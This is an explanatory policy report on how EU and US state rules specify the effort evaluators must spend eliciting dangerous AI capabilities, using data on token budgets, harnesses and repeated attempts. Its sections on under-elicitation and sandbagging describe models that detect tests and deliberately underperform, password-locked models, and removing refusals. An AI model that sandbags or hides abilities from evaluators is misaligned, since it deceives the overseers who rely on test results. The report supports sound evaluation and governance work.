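# How laws and codes specify how hard evaluators must try to draw out an AI model's capabilities

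## What capability elicitation is and which laws bear on it

Capability elicitation is technical work to bring out what an AI model can do, so that tests measure its attainable abilities and not only its default behaviour. It matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and they increasingly use the results to justify the release. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), developers now deploy models based on tests in which the model could not do the dangerous thing. Laws in the European Union and three American states bear on this testing, but it is an open question whether any of them can specify how hard the tester must try.

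Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice server and read a certain file. The model takes a few steps, stops, and reports that it cannot continue. It scores zero whether it lacks the skill or was held back by a fixable problem, such as the tester's software cutting off half the instructions or the model stopping early with most of its budget unused. If the problem was fixable, the model might succeed on a second run after an afternoon of repairs.

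METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published example guidelines that sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. A "spurious" failure, such as one caused by truncated instructions or a refusal on ethical grounds, has little to do with underlying ability. A small repair removes it, and the same repair works on nearly every other task. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. As a rule of thumb, an attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same mistake keeps recurring in the same direction.

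METR offered all this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation using the method or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. So the tester has to judge whether a model lacks a capability or was not pushed hard enough to show it, and a law about effort has to constrain that judgement in some way.

### The techniques

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists most of the common techniques. The practice server can illustrate each of them.

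*Prompting* takes the fewest resources. Instead of just ordering the model to read the file, the tester tells it to break the job into parts, list the programs running on the server, and look for a known flaw in each. *Repeated attempts* take more resources. The tester runs the task fifty times and counts a success if any run gets in, a scoring method called pass@n. The checklist *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends pass@n where it fits the threat, as with code, and otherwise allows weaker methods such as best-of-n, which selects one answer from many. Pass@n fits a server break-in because the attacker needs only one way in and knows at once when an attempt has worked. Someone following a laboratory procedure may get no such signal and may not be able to make fifty tries.

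*Longer reasoning* means allowing the model more test-time compute, which is the computation it uses while working on a task. If the tester raises the limit, the model can check its plan of attack before acting on it. *Scaffolding* is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. On the practice server, it might record which passwords the model has tried and show them to it again when the early part of the session no longer fits into what the model can read at once. *Tools* are what the scaffolding connects to, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. The model needs a command line, for example, to carry out a break-in rather than only describe one.

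*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself through further training on a smaller set of examples. Here the tester might use worked solutions to other practice servers. METR regards some basic fine-tuning, for following instructions and using tools, as part of the minimum. The last technique is the *removal of refusals*. If a model refuses to attack the server, the tester can't tell how well it could have done so. The tester therefore trains the refusals away or obtains a helpful-only version, which the developer trained to follow instructions but did not train to refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning and refusal removal usually depend on the developer's cooperation. An outside evaluator with an ordinary customer account can write better prompts but generally cannot get a helpful-only version.

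METR gives three reasons to test a model in forms other than the product its developer sells. First, thieves or insiders may get hold of the model and modify it. Second, even if they cannot, a widely used model will have users who try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that someone has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability. UK AISI cites research that compares the gains from elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

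METR aims to elicit capabilities within reach of "plausible amounts" of further work on the model. The EU's AI code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines elicitation by the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". Neither standard requires testers to find everything a model could conceivably do, and under both, someone must decide what is plausible or likely.

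### Under-elicitation and sandbagging

Under-elicitation is testing with too little or the wrong kind of effort, so that the result understates what the model can do. It is hard to notice from outside because careless testing of a dangerous model can produce the same low score as thorough testing of a harmless one. It also suits a developer who wants to release the model. Tests can also overstate what a model can do, for example when it has memorised the solutions to the test tasks, so METR advises developers to keep those solutions out of the training data. Fine-tuning a model on practice servers is legitimate elicitation, but fine-tuning it on the test server is closer to giving it the answers.

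A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. The Code lists this under "deception" and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and performs below its ability. Sandbagging can produce a false result even if the tester has taken all the usual steps to elicit the model's capabilities.

Researchers study sandbagging by producing it on purpose. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) covers two ways to do this. In one, the prompt instructs the model to do badly and gives it an incentive to comply. In the other, called password locking, the model is trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain string. The experimenters then try to recover the hidden ability, for example by showing the model five worked examples or fine-tuning it on a few correct demonstrations. The paper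 describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method and a strong one.

Tests that only vary the input give just a lower bound on the capability of a model of this sort, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* points out, whereas edits to the model's internals can support a more conservative estimate. Hofstätter and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such edit, activation steering, which alters the signals inside a model while it runs, failed to bring out hidden abilities. The newer paper finds that a version of activation steering aimed at the right components matches fine-tuning on password-locked models. A legal text that listed the effective techniques in 2025 might already need revising.

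These experiments provide limited evidence because the researchers planted the hidden ability and knew what to look for. A tester with an unfamiliar model does not know whether it has any hidden abilities left to recover.

### Two things that elicitation is not

Choosing the test is separate from eliciting the model's capabilities on it. METR's guidelines take a set of tasks as given and cover how to get the model's true score on them. A tester can do that very well with a multiple-choice biology quiz and still learn little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. A law that required great effort in elicitation but let the tester choose any test would have an obvious gap, though not the one this report examines.

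Elicitation also differs from testing whether safeguards hold. Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers elicitation, and Appendix 3.3 covers the effectiveness of mitigations, including under attack by fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The two are easy to confuse because the same fine-tuning run can serve both purposes. But a capability tester tries to get past refusals, while a safeguard tester counts them as successes and measures how much pressure they withstand. A developer's report that its model refused nearly every dangerous request is therefore evidence about the safeguard, but hardly any evidence about what the model could have done without it.

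### The European rules

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples (CSET 2025).

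Article 55(1)(a), which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces, requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing with the aim of identifying and mitigating systemic risks.

The clause does not mention elicitation, and it leaves unclear how much effort a provider must make. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, so a provider could run an up-to-date benchmark with one bare prompt per question and argue that it had met the letter of the law. The clause's stated aim of identifying risks weakens that argument, because a test with little chance of finding a risk is a poor way to identify it. The term "adversarial testing" does little to clarify the duty, since it could mean either attacking safeguards or searching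 for hidden ability.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of that chapter as the concrete form of the evaluation duty. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On the same page, the Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. CSET used a stronger phrase, "presumption of conformity",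 which does not appear on the Commission's page.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. Many signatories probably have no model covered by the safety chapter, since the experts who led its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and prove compliance some other way.

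The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) lists independent external model evaluations among their subjects. Civil-society groups, politicians and researchers have complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

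### The American state laws

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The act requires large developers to write, follow and publish their own safety framework.

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq briefing of April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both the RAISE Act and California's act as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

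Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the act as largely modelled on the other two laws, but new in requiring developers to hire independent auditors. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Ways to set the effort

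An effort standard is a legal rule on how hard someone must try, rather than on what they must achieve. For elicitation, a drafter could write one by naming the technique, either outright ("fine-tune the model before testing it") or by requiring the best methods available at the time, as "state of the art" does. The drafter could also require testers to try as hard as a particular adversary would, such as a criminal group with a certain level of skill and money. Another option is to prescribe inputs, such as working days, staff or compute, which are easier to count. The drafter can also specify the model version, for instance a helpful-only one, to deal with refusals before the test begins.

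Reasonableness is a much looser standard, familiar from negligence law, that depends on what a careful tester in the same position would have done. Or the law can let the developer set the standard in a written promise that it must then keep.

These approaches mix in practice, since a company's self-written commitments can include an adversary standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which commits the company to scale its elicitation resources to those of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave it 75% on their criterion for matching the effort of threat actors and asked for two missing details, namely what resources the company assumes those actors have and how much compute it spends on fine-tuning.

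## How far results move with effort, and why there is no natural stopping point

A legal standard of effort matters only if trying harder changes the result, and recent measurements show that it can. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

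The difference lay in the harness, which is the scaffolding through which the model played. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to save space, a technique called compaction. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

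| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

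At every setting, the test that produced the higher score also cost less, so under a rule that measured effort in dollars, the lower-scoring tests would count as more strenuous.

OpenAI had the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the problem to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent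 with this result.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness because a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. That is a good reason to limit effort when ranking models, but not in a safety test, where the tester wants to know what someone could get out of the model. The evidence from hacking tests is more relevant to the law, because solving puzzle games is not a dangerous capability.

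### Token budgets in hacking tests

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a model may use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, the British institute AISI raised that cap and measured ability as a time horizon, here the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the best models' horizon on short hacking tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

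Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for work that takes a human an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. One of its tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI nevertheless uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

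AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with Irregular, which runs its own hacking evaluations. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many such runs.

In that experiment, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million. The success rate must level off somewhere before 100%, but until then the curve has no bend where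 a tester could reasonably stop.

AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. It also notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

### Where more budget does little

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked the effect outside cybersecurity under controlled conditions. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five tests with the same simple scaffold and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model ran every task ten separate times. In half the runs, the software showed the model its answer's score, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both cases, the model could submit new answers up to 999 times.

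The gain from the budget that published evaluations typically use to the new, larger one varied a great deal:

- about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics
- about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields
- 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software tests
- 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning.

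The first two averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Scores on the software tests changed little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large, up to 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro. In AISI's data on short hacking tasks, which the paper also analyses, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

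On HealthBench, extra tokens barely improved performance, but allowing models to resubmit raised it by 14 points. The flat curve for tokens therefore did not show the limit of what the models could do. Splitting the same total budget into ten short runs, instead of one long one, raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, though, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Two developers could thus use the same amount of computation on the same model and truthfully report quite different results.

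These scores count the best answer in a run, which overstates the model's performance if nobody could tell which answer was best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests, most of all on HealthBench. Their figures are conservative in other respects, because they used one scaffold and left out more elaborate search methods. They present their results as a lower bound.

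### What a small budget can add

An attacker doesn't need a large budget to improve a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) set a budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, costing under $36. The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that anyone can modify. On a single attempt, it solved 58% of 36 tasks from a high-school hacking competition.

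They then tried five ways to improve it without outside help: allowing more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, letting the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, letting it redesign its own workflow, and training it further on 33 of its own successful runs. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Within the $36 budget, it raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which works out to 81% or higher. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the baseline counts only one attempt, while the improved figure counts a success in any of several.

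Researchers had noticed this effect when models were much weaker. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared techniques by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, GPT-3.5 running inside a scaffold that searched through possible solutions beat GPT-4 given only basic prompting on a programming test, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train.

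Those estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. One of their calculations gave a gain of more than a millionfold, and they call some of their estimates implausibly high. The newer experiments are better evidence for the size of the effect, but none gives a figure that holds for all models and tests.

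### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the part of effort whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That comes to 18% in 10 attempts, 51% in 35 and 87% in 100.

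Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model has at least a 50% chance of completing this task. The model is well below that threshold if the tester allows 10 attempts, and just above it if the tester allows 35. If the rule doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose it and so determine whether the model reaches the threshold, without reporting anything false.

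Evaluators have used quite different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 10 in the British and American government institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If one success counts as a pass, a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would score 18%, 22% and 45% respectively.

In a recital of the EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories recognise that risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the computing resources available when the model is in use. That would cover a user with enough computing power for a hundred attempts, but the recital gives no number.

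The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, which is often untrue. A model that averages 2% on a test of 50 tasks may solve one task every time and the other 49 never, in which case a hundred more attempts will leave its score at 2%. Models also get stuck. On four of the five tests in the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

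The target can also change between attempts. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the attacker cannot keep trying. Wei and colleagues treat such environments separately and use the success rate on a single attempt to measure performance in them.

In other cases the formula's estimate is too low. A model that learns from its failures does better than one that starts over each time, which is why rewriting the prompt worked better than plain repetition in the $36 experiment.

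Small samples can also make estimates unreliable. To estimate the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, evaluators often make a few more than 10 runs and calculate how likely a random 10 of them would be to include a success. If only one of 12 runs succeeds, the estimate is 83%, even though that run may have been lucky. When McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, they guarded against this by counting a task as within reach only if at least two separate runs had solved it.

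### Why no amount of effort is complete

Even a rule that fixed the number of attempts, the number of tokens and the harness would leave out techniques that nobody had tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation a developer should do. It cites work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on a security benchmark by a factor of up to 20. If someone discovers a technique like that after release, the developer may have released the model without sufficient safeguards.

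One response is to keep increasing the effort until the score stops rising. Wei and colleagues recommend this for attempts and steps, and want evaluators to show that the score has stopped rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. This is a sensible way to test whether more of one kind of effort would still improve results, and a law could require it.

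When results level off as one kind of effort increases, another kind may still raise them. A different harness would have given Astra 98% at the low reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, its score rose by 16 points from the medium to the high setting, then by 4.5 and 3.4 points at the next two settings. A tester who saw only the Standard figures might have expected the score to level off between 60% and 70%.

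Another possible stopping point is the budget at which each success costs least. Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The figure is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again as more money goes into runs that fail. The AISI experiment suggests setting the budget near the lowest point. That suits an attacker who wants many successes at the lowest price, but one who needs a single success against a valuable target might pay more, so this budget is not a safe upper limit.

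Google DeepMind's paper also considers a stricter rule, that developers put in more effort than any threat actor is likely to. It calls this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort", and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. The paper does not estimate what the rule would cost, and Google DeepMind is one of the companies that would have to pay for it. At about $10 a run, matching an attacker's token budget looks affordable. The objection is stronger for work that takes skilled staff weeks, such as building a scaffold for each threat, because those people could be improving safeguards instead.

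### A safety margin in place of effort

If testing can't find everything, a developer can act before the measured score reaches the danger level. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. They advise testing with the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and triggering protective measures early to allow for later improvements. One way to create a buffer is to lower the pass mark. In the 2023 policy they cite, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. Google DeepMind's paper describes two other buffers, one measured in "effective compute" and the other in months.

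The EU Code deals with margins in Measure 4.1, which covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory describes and justifies its own acceptance criteria, including its risk tiers. The signatory will therefore probably be the first to propose the size of a margin, and it will need evidence to defend that proposal.

The experiments suggest margins of very different sizes. On AISI's hacking tasks, a developer who tested with 2.5 million tokens and was worried about a 14-hour horizon would have to act when the measured horizon reached 2 hours, a sevenfold margin. For Wei and colleagues' agent, a factor of 1.4 would cover the gain they found, but not any further gain an attacker with more money might achieve. On SWE-Bench Pro, a margin for the effect of tokens could be under one percentage point. In the Standard harness at the low setting, Astra would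 have needed a margin of 80 points, which would put most models over the threshold on most tests.

A margin in months can also be too small. AISI estimated that the time horizon in its cyber tests had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured with the 2.5-million cap. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 13 months of progress. If a developer tested with the small budget and allowed a six-month buffer, the gap would exceed the buffer even before anyone invented a new technique.

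A margin also cannot correct a score of zero that results from the budget running out, because multiplying zero by seven still gives zero. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's earlier experiment would have scored zero for this reason at 10 million tokens. Before applying a margin, evaluators therefore have to put in enough effort to produce a few successes or to show that more budget makes no difference.

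A developer could base the margin on its own data by running part of the test at several budgets and with more than one harness, measuring how far the score moves, and using at least that difference as the margin for the rest. It has to measure this on the current model, because a margin based on an older model could be too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets than older ones do.

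Davidson and colleagues would accept a smaller buffer if the developer monitors how people use the model after release and can block dangerous enhancements. The developer can do this while the model runs on its own servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or someone steals them, the developer loses that control, and the buffer has to cover any enhancements others may later add.

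## "At least state-of-the-art" elicitation in the EU Code of Practice

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that allows for several uncertainties, including under-elicitation. The drafters evidently expected some tests to understate what a model can do, even after a signatory had tried to prevent it. Appendix 3.2 governs how hard the signatory must try. It is about 150 words long, and much of what it requires depends on which words create duties and which only give examples.

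### The wording of Appendix 3.2

In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories "will ensure" that their evaluations have "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must do this by using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging.

Possible methods include adapting test-time compute, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user may send in a given period), scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and working on its prompts. The appendix ends with two minimum requirements. A signatory must match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the conditions in which it expects people to use the model.

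| Part of Appendix 3.2 | Words that introduce it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art level of elicitation | "will ensure" | duty |
| State-of-the-art techniques that serve both aims | "by using" | duty |
| Test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering | "such as" | examples |
| Matching misuse actors and expected use | "will at least" | duty, as a minimum |

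The appendix applies "state-of-the-art" to both the level of elicitation and the techniques, which fills a gap in Article 55, where the phrase describes only protocols and tools. A signatory who built an excellent scaffold but gave the model only enough budget for a few steps would have used a state-of-the-art technique without reaching a state-of-the-art level. But the appendix doesn't specify a unit for measuring the level, whether tokens, attempts or days.

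The words "such as" make the list of methods optional. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that readers should understand "as the minimum required". It does not define "such as", so that phrase keeps its ordinary meaning. The drafters used "including" in the next appendix, 3.3, which requires signatories to test their safeguards "including under adversarial pressure". A signatory must therefore attack its own safeguards, but no clause requires it to fine-tune a model when measuring the model's capabilities.

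In practice the difference may be small, because a signatory that never fine-tunes has to show that its other methods reached the same level. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of their justifications for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, so that the AI Office can ask for them.

"Minimise" is the hardest word in the appendix to apply because, taken literally, it sets no stopping point, and evaluators can always try something more. Other passages limit this requirement. The glossary defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". Recital (c) adds that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

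Recital (i) supports the opposite view, because it calls for a purposive reading focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The most plausible result is that a signatory must choose, from the best existing techniques, those that leave the least risk of under-elicitation, but need not invent new ones. How long it must keep using them remains open.

Minimising deception is a separate duty, which a signatory can neglect even while reducing under-elicitation in general. For example, a larger token budget helps a model that is trying to break into a practice server, but does little if the model has recognised the test and is deliberately failing it. None of the six listed methods is aimed specifically at this problem, although fine-tuning can address it. The glossary's examples of sound testing are more relevant because they include techniques that measure or reduce a model's ability to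 evade oversight.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In principle, the AI Office could accept that a company had followed Appendix 3.2 and still find that it had breached Article 55.

### Why industry custom is no defence

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy sets out a ladder of three terms:

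- *Best practice* is whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- *State of the art* is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- *Appropriate* means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A measure can be appropriate by following best practice, by following the state of the art, or by going beyond both.

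Measure 5.1 requires only that safety mitigations be appropriate, so a signatory may sometimes be able to defend its safeguards by pointing to what its competitors do. That defense fails for elicitation, which must be at least state-of-the-art, a higher standard than best practice. If every provider settled on ten attempts per hacking task, a signatory who cited its rivals would show only that it had followed best practice. If published experiments found that models were still succeeding on new tasks at fifty attempts, the AI Office could cite those experiments as the state of the art.

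This rule is demanding, and it is sensible for a small industry in which every company benefits from low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. The safety chapter covers so few companies that common practice could settle at a level of effort convenient for them, without anyone planning it.

The definition has a flaw, though. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and the state of the art is defined as going beyond best practice. If all providers adopted the best existing technique, it would become best practice, and the state of the art would be something better that nobody had yet invented. The drafters almost certainly did not intend to put companies in breach because their competitors had adopted the same technique. It makes more sense to read "goes beyond" as meaning that the standard is not limited to customary practice.

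The definition also does not require a technique at the "forefront" to be published, affordable or proven on real models. The improved version of activation steering, for example, is at the forefront of research, but its success was on models with planted abilities. A signatory who keeps using fine-tuning can reasonably argue that the newer method has so far only equalled it. If a later experiment showed that steering recovered abilities fine-tuning missed, that argument would be much weaker, even though the Code's wording would be the same.

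The standard can also change after a model's release. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. One example is a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". The update requires a full new risk assessment, and Appendix 3.2 applies again. A new scaffold published in March could therefore oblige a company to retest a model it released in January, if the scaffold made enough difference to cast doubt on the January result.

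### A technique that only one laboratory knows

Suppose a laboratory finds a training recipe that uses a few hundred examples and raises its model's success rate on practice servers from 20% to 60%. The laboratory has not published the recipe, and no rival knows of it.

The laboratory itself probably has to use the recipe in its tests. The glossary refers to research and technology in general, not only published work, and a recipe that triples the success rate seems to be at the forefront. The other terms of Appendix 3.2 also support this reading. If the laboratory tests without the recipe and reports 20%, it has not minimised the risk of under-elicitation, because it knows that the figure is much too low and how to correct it. It also could not easily argue that 60% is outside the range that "can likely be attained", because it has already attained 60%.

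The laboratory could reply that "state of the art" commonly refers to the condition of a field, which cannot include what only one member knows. It might add that no criminal has the recipe. That would help with the floor for misuse actors, but the floor is a minimum and does not reduce the general duty above it. If the laboratory planned to use the recipe in a product, the floor for expected use would also apply.

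Read literally, the forefront now includes the recipe, so a rival that doesn't know the recipe falls short and has no way to find out. A duty that no one could knowingly perform makes little sense, and the AI Office would have trouble defending it. Under the better reading, each signatory is responsible for applying public knowledge and its own discoveries.

This gives companies a reason to avoid elicitation research, even though Recital (f) encourages signatories to advance the state of the art in safety. A company that invests in this research raises its own legal duty, while one that does none can test to the public standard and report a lower score.

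The AI Office can do little to reduce this difference between the laboratory and its rival. If the laboratory uses its recipe, it has to describe in its Model Report how it elicited the model, so the Office may learn of the recipe. But the Act requires the Office to treat that information as confidential, so it cannot simply pass the recipe to the rival. If the laboratory doesn't use the recipe, the Office may never hear of it, because a description of how the laboratory tested its model need not cover the methods it decided against.

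An earlier version of the Code dealt with much of this directly.

### How the wording changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The first draft called for a "best-in-class level of capability elicitation" that would "fully elicit the capabilities of a model". It also called for tests of the model inside a system that would reveal its "maximum potential" to pose systemic risks. No one can follow that instruction literally, and the drafters seem to have recognized this. In a box of open questions beside the measure on evaluations, they asked what factors might determine "whether an evaluation was thorough enough".

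Five weeks later, the second draft replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art" and "fully" with "appropriately". It also said that a signatory would be presumed to have reached the required level if its combination of techniques "matches the best-known combination of techniques for the evaluated model, or comparable models". The comparison was to cover the best techniques that companies used internally as well as those that outsiders had documented and could reproduce.

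That wording nearly settles the case of the secret recipe. The laboratory would have to count the recipe because it uses the technique internally, while the rival would look to public methods and its own. Under the presumption, an inspector could also have asked whether a known combination works better on this kind of model and whether the company used it.

Other features of the second draft were later dropped or changed. The draft treated an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators, so the judgement depended on a wider group than the providers. For the most severe risks, signatories were to roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety projects, and the draft set targets in engineering hours. Its wording on sandbagging was weaker than the final Code's, since signatories would commit only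 "to striving" to use suitable methods.

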